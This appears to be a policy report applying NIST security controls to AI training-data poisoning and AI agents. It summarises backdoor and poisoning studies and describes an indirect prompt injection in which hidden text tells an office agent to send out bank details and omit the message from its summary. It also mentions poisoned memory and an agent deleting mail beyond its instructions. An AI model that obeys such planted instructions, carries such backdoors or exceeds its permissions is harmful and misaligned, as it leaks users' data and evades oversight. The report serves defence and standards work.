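PW.3.3 calls for adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, in the training and testing data. The employer might include résumés with hidden instructions, each paired with the score it deserves, so that the model learns to ignore the instructions. This mainly helps against attacks on the finished model and would not remove poison elsewhere in the dataset. However, *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a related method intended to neutralise backdoors without knowing the attacker's trigger. Developers add their own poisoned samples during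 instruction tuning, the stage where a model learns to follow requests. Booth and colleagues recommend testing adversarial samples and putting guardrails on their use, which is sensible because a wrongly labelled sample itself poisons the data. Developers should also mark the samples clearly, or the anomaly detector they run for PW.3.1 may remove them.

The remaining task, PS.3.2, covers provenance records for each release. Its second recommendation is to track models trained on sensitive data, such as health or payment records, and decide whether to restrict each model to people who already have access to that data. NSA similarly advises classifying an AI system's output at the same level as its input. Under such a restriction, only staff cleared to read every old application could use a version of the grants assistant fine-tuned on all of them.

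### The controls proposed for the overlays

The overlay outline lists four entries that apply directly to these tasks. All four are candidates, so NIST has not yet written AI-specific text for them.

| Control | What it requires | In moderate baseline | Possible use for training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-4, provenance | Valid records of the origin of, and changes to, chosen systems, components and associated data | No | Record each dataset's source, owner and edits |
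| SI-10, information input validation | Checks that chosen inputs are valid | Yes | Reject sensor readings outside the possible range |
| SI-12(2), minimising personal information | Chosen techniques to limit personal information in testing, training and research | No | Remove names and addresses before fine-tuning |
| SI-19(6), differential privacy | Random noise in results before anyone reports them | No | Limit what a model can reveal about one person |

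SR-4 needs the least adaptation. Its text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SR-4 Provenance*, already covers "associated data", so an agency only has to name its training sets in the blank. The accompanying discussion, in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-04*, adds that organisations should prevent and monitor unauthorised changes to the provenance records. Otherwise, the employee who altered the hiring outcomes could also alter those records.

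NSA describes how to build such a record. The developer keeps an append-only database, in which people can add entries but not overwrite them. Whoever changes the data signs the new version, and the training software checks the database's certificate before each run. If the check fails, the developer stops the training and audits the database. An assessor could test this by changing one entry in a copy and seeing whether the training job stops, which is clearer than asking whether the organisation "considers" provenance. The signature shows who made a change, but not whether that person was honest.

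SI-10 suits the maintenance model better than the recruitment model. A vibration reading has a physical range, so software can reject anything outside it. The outline also proposes SI-10(5), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. A factory can list its own sensors as trusted sources, but an employer can't limit applications to people it already trusts. Even in the factory, a false reading from a listed sensor would pass if it fell within the normal range.

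NIST probably wrote SI-12(2) with staff training in mind, but it fits model training well. Removing personal information is often the easiest protection, because a model can't reveal a bank account number that was never in its training data. But removing names may not be enough when other details identify someone, such as being the only fire chief in a small town. Removing personal information also conflicts with the suggestion in PS.1.2 to keep training data for later investigation, unless the developer stores the reduced version.

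### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on any single record. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, and M is a procedure with some randomness in it. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

For example, an employer wants to publish how many applicants disclosed a disability last year. The true number is 12, including an applicant called Ana. A former colleague of hers knows about all the other applicants and has counted 11 who disclosed one. If the employer publishes the exact figure, the colleague learns that Ana disclosed a disability.

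The employer therefore adds random noise to the count. One time in three, it publishes the true count. Otherwise it publishes a higher or lower number, and each further step from the true count is half as likely as the one before.

| Published number | Probability if Ana disclosed (true count 12) | Probability if she did not (true count 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 11 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 12 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
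| 13 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

In every row one probability is twice the other, so e^ε = 2 and ε is about 0.69. If the colleague initially thought Ana was equally likely to have disclosed or not, he can be at most two-thirds sure after seeing the published number. The published number is still useful because it is within two of the true number five times out of six.

An error of two matters far more in a count of 12 than in a count of 1,200. Gary Howarth of NIST says that small groups also stand out more and may need more noise to protect them. Publishing repeated counts weakens the protection too. If the employer published a second count with fresh noise, the colleague could be four-fifths sure after seeing both.

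To train a model with differential privacy, developers usually limit how far any one example can change the weights at each step, then add noise to the combined change. SI-19(6) does not mention this technique, but its discussion, in myctrl.tools' *SI-19(6) Differential Privacy*, says that differential privacy can produce machine-learning classifiers as well as answers to database queries. Differential privacy lowers accuracy. The discussion also assumes that each record comes from one person. That is true of a table of applicants but often not of text, where one person's details may appear in dozens of emails. With ten records about Ana, the factor of two in the example becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which gives her very little protection.

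An agency also needs to know what ε a supplier used, since a large enough value makes the guarantee meaningless, and SI-19(6) sets no limit on it. In March 2025, NIST published separate guidelines for evaluating these guarantees, SP 800-226. Howarth says there is "no simple answer" to balancing privacy with usefulness.

In principle, the same limit on each record's influence should also hinder poisoning. It helps against one poisoned document, but the guarantee weakens with each one added, and an attacker can write several hundred.

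### How much poison a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and increased the amount of training data with model size, as is usual. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

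The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken, and the increase in the poisoned models exceeded 200.

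Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

These results make the human review suggested under PW.3.1 look weak for large datasets. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. A team that read 100,000 of them at random would have about a 9 per cent chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned documents. Automated filters can read every document and would probably catch gibberish, but they have to find nearly all the poisoned documents, since missing 250 may be enough for the attack to work.

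The finding also undermines NSA's advice to add clean data until it "outnumbers" the poison and the model forgets it. NSA limits this advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues successfully poisoned models with very few. The order of training may matter more than the proportions of clean and poisoned data. When the researchers continued training on clean data alone, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German gradually weakened.

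#### Whether backdoors last

Producing gibberish is only a nuisance. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Two studies from 2026 tested this for other kinds of poison, and their results differed considerably.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The rate was 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest.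 When the trigger was a rare string of characters, even the largest model reached only 10.5 per cent.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a capability check would not have exposed them. Hu and colleagues also tried much less poison, using the rare string. With 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. That was a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored lower, so the exact figure means little. Still, the result suggests that 250 documents is not a universal threshold, and that a more complicated behaviour may need many more.

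Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference instead, such as favouring one aircraft maker over another. At the same 0.1 per cent, poisoning moved their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) 19 percentage points towards the attacker's choice. After instruction tuning on clean data, the shift fell to 2.6 points. Clean training probably removes a general preference more easily because the preference affects answers to many kinds of question, whereas clean training may never affect a rule that applies only after a particular trigger. The models were small, and neither study shows what would happen in one a hundred times larger.

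*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences that filter or rewrite data against one attack that poisons fine-tuning data, and none reliably stopped it. In that attack, the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number.

### What provenance checks can catch on the open web

Provenance checks work best when a trustworthy original exists. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. If a domain on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and replace its contents. NSA reports that buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one dataset. To prevent this, the person who compiles the list can attach a hash of each item, and developers can discard any download that does not match.

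Hashes are less useful for sites such as Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages at known times. An attacker can make a false edit just before the site copies a page, and the hash will match the poisoned version. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. The agency recommends copying pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them.

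A general web crawl has no original to compare against. Web pages change constantly for good reasons, so a changed hash is almost no evidence of tampering. NSA suggests trusting an item only when it appears on many sites, for example an image with the same caption. This is much less practical for prose, because most useful writing appears in one place, and anyone who can post the same claim on thousands of sites has an advantage under this rule.

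A page can also come from exactly where the record says it did and still contain poison, because strangers can write on it. Graf and colleagues estimated how often planted comments would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion of those pages to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality. The overall chance for a crawled page is therefore

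0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

That is about twice Wikipedia's share of documents in the dataset they studied. At this rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final set would have to try posting on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automation. The estimated rate may be too high, since the researchers did not post on real sites, and many sites block automated comments. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In a separate test, rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims.

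A developer could reduce this risk by recording provenance in more detail. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time. PW.3.2 does not specify how detailed a record should be, so a developer could satisfy it with a list of web addresses that treats a newspaper article and the comments beneath it as one source.

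Buyers of finished models depend on the developer's records. NSA advises them to seek certification that a model's training data contained no *known* compromised data. A developer could honestly certify this after a poor search, so the buyer should also ask for test results from the filters. NSA says organisations that train their own models should not use web-crawled data until better ways of establishing trust exist, unless they have the resources to check it properly.

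Even a careful developer will miss some poisoned data. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them, as well as its training data, because a backdoor like the one they planted causes no damage until the agent runs the command.

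## AI agents and controls written for people and programs

Hu and colleagues' advice to check an agent's actions before it takes them fits SP 800-53 well, since much of the catalogue is about who may do what on a system. But its access controls are mostly written for people, whose jobs and intentions stay much the same from day to day, and programs, which behave as their code specifies until someone changes it. The catalogue also covers processes that act on behalf of a user, such as a mail program that sends what its owner typed. An AI agent is formally such a process, but it chooses its own steps, and text it reads along the way can change those choices.

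The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an agent system as having at least one generative model and scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools to act with. Text from a stranger can influence the model, and the tools determine how much harm results.

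### An office agent and a hostile message

Suppose Maria, who handles payments at the grants agency, has an office agent that can read and send her mail, edit her calendar and open her team's files. Each morning she asks it to summarise new messages, arrange meetings and answer routine questions. One message appears to come from a town treasurer who wants a meeting. The message also contains instructions, in tiny text below the signature, to reply with the file of towns' bank details attached and to leave the message out of the summary.

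This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack hidden in material the agent reads. If it works, the file leaves the agency and Maria sees an ordinary summary.

#### Identification and authentication

IA-2 requires an organisation to identify and authenticate each of its users and to link each user's identity to the processes acting for that user. IA-9 requires it to identify and authenticate the services and applications it selects, but no baseline includes this control. With both controls in place, the agency can give the agent its own account, tie that account to Maria's, and reject any other program that claims to be her agent.

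Many organisations skip this step. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes people giving agents their own credentials, after which nobody can tell the agent's actions from theirs. It also warns about API keys, which programs use in place of passwords, because they often stay valid for a long time, give broad access and work for anyone who finds them. Organisations can already replace these keys with short-lived credentials that work only for particular services. The post recommends building on existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a user grant a program limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE, which issues identities to running software.

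These measures would not stop the treasurer's message. The agent is Maria's, its credentials are valid, and the mail server correctly accepts them. The weak point is the instruction, which nobody has authenticated. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) argued in a comment to NIST that it may be impossible to remove prompt injections completely because language models do not clearly separate instructions from data.

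Checking the sender's address would help only a little, since even a genuine treasurer has no authority over Maria's agent. IA-2 and IA-9 can therefore stay unchanged for accounts, but the catalogue needs new text on the source of instructions. It could require a system to record where each piece of text came from and to follow instructions only from sources the organisation has chosen.

#### Least privilege

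AC-6 still works very well for permissions the agent never needs. Maria's agent has no reason to change payment records or open personnel files, and if it lacks permission to do so, no attacker's message can make it do either.

The permissions the agent does need are harder to deal with. The morning routine requires reading mail, opening files and sending replies, and those three are enough for the leak. Removing any one of them would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer do the whole job. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when an organisation deploying it cannot fully predict which actions it will need to take. The draft AC-6 text for predictive AI lets permissions change between training and use, but an agent may need them to change within a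 single task.

AC-4, the control on information flow, is a partial answer and is already in the moderate baseline. The agency could use it to block the file of bank details from going to any outside address, whoever sends it. That rule would stop the attachment without any AI-specific text. It would be less reliable if the agent copied two account numbers into the body of a reply, or if Maria sometimes had a good reason to send a town its own details.

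New text could make permissions depend on what the agent has read. For example, Maria's agent could send attachments without her approval while it handled only her requests and internal files. Once it opened a message from outside, it would need her approval to send any attachment out of the agency. An assessor could test this by planting a harmless message.

The approval rule works only if Maria reads what she approves. NIST's post compares agents that constantly ask for permission with attacks that bombard people with login requests until they accept one. If Maria had to approve 40 replies a day, she would soon approve them without looking. She might see only two requests a week, and think about each, if the agent asked only about attachments going outside the organization.

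#### Logging

AU-3 requires audit records to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. If the agent has its own account, the records would show that it sent the file of bank details to an outside address at 8.14 on Tuesday, acting for Maria. An investigator could find the leak even though it was missing from the summary.

However, the records might not show why the agent sent the file, because AU-3 does not specifically require an organisation to keep the text that led to an action. The investigator may be unable to tell whether Maria asked for the file to be sent, the agent made a mistake or a stranger's message caused it. New text should require a linked record of the user's request, the outside material the agent read and the tools it then used. This record would contain private correspondence, so the agency would have to restrict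 access to it and decide how long to keep it.

Booth and colleagues ask how agents could verifiably log their intent as well as their actions. Logged intent would be unreliable, because an agent that has followed a hostile instruction may give a false but plausible explanation of what it did, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. They also doubt that people can effectively review the long records of tool use that most agent products already show. The agency would therefore need software to search the records for suspicious sequences, such as an outside message followed by an outgoing file.

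#### Change control

CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which kinds of change it will control, then review, approve and record them. The agency can apply it to the agent's model version, standing instructions, permissions and list of tools. If the supplier replaces the model, the agency can at least require notice and rerun its tests.

Agents can also change without a change request. The Model Context Protocol, which Booth and colleagues list among the standards NIST may use, lets agents discover and use outside tools. An agent that discovers a new tool during a task has, in effect, altered its own configuration. CM-7(5) already allows only approved software to run, and the agency could address this problem by extending its approved list to cover tools.

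Memory is more difficult. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and the treasurer's message might lead Maria's agent to save a note to copy an outside address on all payment mail. The agent would behave differently the next day, though nobody had changed the model, instructions or tools. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that separate research teams demonstrated within ten days in July.

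Nobody could approve every note an agent adds to its memory, so CM-3 needs different text for these changes. It could require the agency to limit which sources may add to the memory, keep dated copies and be able to restore an earlier one. CAISI also asks how well developers can undo an agent's unwanted actions. The agency can easily restore last week's notes, but it can't recall a file that a thief has already downloaded.

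### How often prompt injection succeeds

The need for new text depends partly on how often such a message would work. In 2025 researchers found EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data without the user doing anything. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites it as a warning for agents that process outside content. The best evidence of how often such messages work comes from tests, because one vulnerability doesn't give a rate.

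Dziemian and colleagues, who include CAISI staff, report on a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with support from AI developers and from government institutes in the US and UK. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to misdirect 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (about 3 per cent) succeeded. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

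To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In one scenario, much like Maria's, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a hostile marketing message contained instructions to mark a notice of a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. One group of strategies transferred across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several model families.

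Unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen in practice. But an attacker who can hold a longer exchange with an agent may do better than the participants, who got one turn per attempt.

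Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes tests of a newer model. Other developers also publish results. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives the company's figures for the later Opus 5. Cross reports OpenAI's October figure for GPT-6 Sol.

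| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models from 2025 | Public competition, per attempt | 0.5% to 8.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
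| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% | Cross |

The tests differ too much to rank the models, but they show clear progress. On the same Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes.

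Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one environment but usually failed in another when the attacker could keep trying. A supplier's best result may therefore be a poor predictor of how well the model will resist attacks in an agency's own installation, so the agency should ask for results from a setting with similar tools.

An attacker can send an office agent many messages at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeded with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

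P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5 per cent chance of success per attempt, the lowest rate in the competition, would have about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks resist every attack and others fail easily, so this calculation tends to overstate the danger. For Opus 4.6, it would turn 17.8 per cent for one attempt into about 98 per cent after 20. Anthropic measured 78.6 per cent after 200, which is lower than the calculation predicts but still clearly shows that repeated attempts help the attacker.

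Some tests of agents in realistic work are less reassuring than the developers' figures. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, and its attacks succeeded against models from every leading provider. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding problems. According to Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), a review of 100 agents in commercial use found that only 11 per cent withstood a single hostile document. That review rated whole products, where weak permissions can matter as much as the model, so its figure isn't comparable with the rates in the table. Even so, an agency would be unwise to treat a low score on a developer's test as a security control.

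### What NIST has produced on agents

In the COSAiS use cases, NIST describes a single agent as able to understand context, reason, plan, adapt and carry out tasks. Its definition for groups of agents adds coordination. If one agent passes a stranger's request to another, the second agent receives it from a trusted source, so an overlay would have to specify how authority should decrease as agents hand work to each other. NIST plans to cover both single agents and groups in IR 8605D, the last volume in the series, but has not yet published a draft.

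#### The identity paper

The paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposes a project on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It comes from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products. Most of its questions are practical, such as whether an agent's identity should last only as long as a task, how to issue and withdraw its keys, and how to tie its actions to a human's approval.

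Booth and colleagues ask whether access policies can change when an agent gains new tools or data. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of an answer that combines several sources and check that the user may see it. Each file Maria's agent opens may be harmless alone, but a summary of several could be sensitive. Record-by-record permissions, the usual approach in SP 800-53, are not enough to decide whether she may see that summary.

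The paper suggests three demonstrations. One involves office agents, similar to Maria's, that manage calendars and work on policy documents. The other two involve agents for security work and for software development. The project would start with agents inside an organisation and leave out those from untrusted outside sources. That makes the first stage manageable, but it postpones a likely situation in which the treasurer also has an agent and the two agents arrange the meeting.

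The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and an online hub where NIST will release material and take feedback as the work proceeds. The project is meant to produce a guide with worked examples from NCCoE's laboratories, but the page does not yet list one.

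#### The request for information

CAISI published its broader request on 8 January 2026 and took comments until 9 March. The request covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which excludes ordinary chatbots. It focused on risks that come from the model rather than familiar software flaws. These risks are hostile data in training or use, planted backdoors, and models that nobody has tampered with but that still threaten security, for example by pursuing a goal in a way their operator did not intend.

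This last group is the furthest from SP 800-53's usual assumptions because it involves neither an attacker nor a conventional fault. Suppose Maria asks her agent to clear her inbox and it deletes every unanswered message. The agent used a valid account and permissions she gave it, so most access controls would flag nothing unusual. Restricting deletion would limit the damage, but only if someone had foreseen that the agent might delete messages.

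NIST published its own account of the responses in May as AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among commenters that agents present new threats, that security concerns are holding back their adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), a Technology Policy Institute review, counts more than 80 substantive comments. The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing documents, including SP 800-53, with overlays or profiles for agents instead of creating a separate framework. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations took this position. Many commenters also wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity and limited permissions that an organisation can withdraw at machine speed.

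There was broad agreement that indirect prompt injection is the leading threat and that a model's resistance to it is not enough. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and others called for at least one layer outside the model that enforces fixed rules. In Maria's case, this could be a mail gateway that blocks the bank file whatever the agent requests. TechNet (2026), a trade association, would combine such rules with defences that use a model's reasoning, which might catch suspicious requests the rules don't cover.

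Cognition, which makes coding agents, recommended running agents in separate virtual machines instead of containers, because containers share the host's operating system kernel. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9 to 99.999 per cent reliable. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, asked CAISI in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) to develop repeatable ways of measuring both reliability and resistance to injection. Without such measurements, an overlay could require an agent to be resistant but could not define a result for assessors to check.

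Several companies are promoting their own designs for agent identity, and Wallsten and Lam also caution that whichever one NIST adopts could become the default that everyone else has to build around. An overlay could reduce this risk by specifying what an identity system must achieve and leaving the choice of technology open.

#### A taxonomy of attacks on agents

On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), numbered SP 2400-102, with comments open until 18 December. The draft builds on the AI 100-2 taxonomy, whose codes the predictive AI outline uses. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and has a new index for those attacks alongside the general index.

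With the index, IR 8605D will be able to cite a specific attack on agents beside each control it includes. The draft may still change after the comments, so an agency that uses the index in its security plan should record which edition it used.

#### Incidents in training and evaluation

Anthropic and Microsoft both told CAISI that existing definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to Wallsten and Lam. The usual federal definition covers threats to information "without lawful authority" and violations of law or policy. Those terms are hard to apply to an agent that an organisation has deliberately given access.

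In October, NIST, NSA and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a partial answer, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also suit organisations that deploy such agents.

| Stage | Practices |
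|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting and analysing evidence; limiting and shutting down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public |

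Many of the detailed steps cite outcomes in CSF 2.0. For example, the step on limiting an agent's access to what its task requires cites PR.AA-05, the outcome on managing permissions. An organisation that already uses the framework can therefore fit the practices into its existing plans.

The document defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Prompt injection counts as an instruction from an adversary, so the leak of Maria's file would not qualify, but an agent deleting her mail against her agency's rules might. An agency still needs its ordinary incident plan for leaks like Maria's, and it may not know which kind of incident it has until someone examines the logs.

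Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly fair, because the agencies wrote the practices mainly for the organisation running the agent. If the agent entered another company's systems, that company would have to depend on the organisation noticing and choosing to tell it. The practices do, however, include coordinating with affected parties and setting up channels for outsiders to report an incident.

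### Whether strict permissions are enough

Most participants in this debate want better identity controls and some adaptation for agents. They disagree about how much the existing controls would achieve if organisations applied them strictly.

The argument for relying on existing controls is that an agent can do harm only through its actions, and each action passes through a mail server, a file store or some other system that can block it regardless of the agent's reasons. Security specialists have dealt for decades with the "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. On this view, most of the danger from agents comes from shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive access, which are old problems with known remedies.

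NIST takes a position close to this one in its blog post, although it calls existing standards a foundation and accepts that they will have to evolve. The approach has a large practical advantage because its protection does not depend on how often prompt injections succeed against a model. For example, a file store that blocks access to personnel records will block every attempt.

Several readers replied to the post that this is not enough. One wrote that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. Another pointed out that after an organisation grants access, an agent may switch tools, turn to other data or pass its work to another agent. Each step can be valid even though the whole sequence no longer serves the user's purpose.

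The disagreement is about whether a system can recognise a harmful action from the action alone. It often can, as when an agent that summarises mail tries to delete a payroll database. But Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions related to the agent's task. An assistant that sorts mail must be able to mark messages as read, so ordinary permissions would not have stopped it from marking the notice of the contract deadline as read. Whether that action was harmful depended on who had asked for it.

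A system that tracks the source of instructions could make this distinction. In CaMeL, a design from 2025, one model plans the task using only the user's request, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. The treasurer's message could supply a date for the meeting but could not add a step that sends a file. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that a version for groups of agents stopped every attack in one benchmark. In another, its task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards applied to each agent separately.

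That drawback is small for an agent with access to bank details. The design suits fixed routines best, because the plan has to exist before the agent reads anything. If Maria tells her agent to do whatever the treasurer needs, the next step depends on the message itself, and the system must either ask her or act on a stranger's text. An agency can avoid much of this difficulty by not giving agents open-ended instructions when outsiders supply the content.

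The case for new text is therefore strong, but it does not require a new catalogue. Strict permissions should come first because agencies can apply them now and they limit the damage from any kind of failure. The most useful addition would be a control enhancement to AC-4 that bases an agent's permissions on the untrusted material it has read. NIST has asked for suggestions of controls that SP 800-53 lacks, and assessors could test this one directly. They could send a harmless message with hidden instructions to a test mailbox, have the agent process it, and check whether the system outside the model blocked the forbidden step. They should also trigger the forbidden step themselves, so that the system is tested even if the model resists the message.

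## The Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help managers decide which security problems deserve money and staff. It proposes how urgent each of the 106 security outcomes in CSF 2.0, called subcategories, is for an organisation that uses AI or faces attackers who do. It doesn't prescribe how to achieve them. For example, it gives top priority to managing the access permissions of AI systems (PR.AA-05), and a manager can do that with any suitable product or process. The SP 800-53 overlays are supposed to supply the detailed controls.

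### From a concept paper to a preliminary draft

In a February 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed that the profile cover three sources of risk: the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defences that use AI. NIST discussed the paper at a workshop in April and held a working session on each subject in August and September. By December, more than 6,500 people had joined the project's community of interest, according to NIST's announcement of the draft profile.

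NIST released the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. This stage comes before what NIST calls the initial public draft, and Megas and colleagues warn that significant changes are possible. NIST has published similar profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. Each covers one industry, so NIST could assume a fair amount about its readers' equipment and threats. But the Cyber AI Profile is meant for readers ranging from a restaurant that forecasts demand with AI to a company that develops its own models.

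### Secure, Defend and Thwart

The three sources of risk in the concept paper became three "focus areas" in the draft, each with a one-word name.

#### Secure: protecting AI systems

Secure covers the AI systems an organisation builds or buys, their supply chains, and the other systems and data they rely on. Megas and colleagues write that the vulnerabilities of AI tend to be harder to predict, diagnose and document than those of other computer systems, and that some are inherent in the model or its training data.

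Many of the notes under Secure apply existing framework outcomes to AI agents. Organisations should give AI systems their own traceable identities (PR.AA-01) and make a human responsible for what each system does (GV.RR-02). They should also sort network traffic into four groups: traffic from people, from ordinary automated programs, from AI tools and from outside (ID.AM-03).

The Cyber AI Profile recommends giving the provenance of training data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware (GV.SC-01). It also suggests recording how a training program alters data in memory (ID.AM-07). This usefully adds to the provenance advice in SP 800-218A, because such changes may leave no trace in the stored dataset.

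The tables do not mention model weights by name. The closest entry is a note under PR.DS-10, on protecting data in use, that a model is generally as sensitive as its training data and the data it can access. This rule suits the grants assistant, whose weights may reveal confidential applications. However, it works badly for a frontier model trained mostly on public web pages, because it would treat the weights as barely sensitive even though they may be the developer's most valuable files.

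#### Defend: using AI for security work

Defend covers AI as a tool for security teams. AI can pick out the most serious alerts from a large number and suggest what to do during an attack. Megas and colleagues also list less obvious uses, such as predicting when equipment will fail, creating realistic phishing exercises for staff, and explaining technical risks to executives in plain language.

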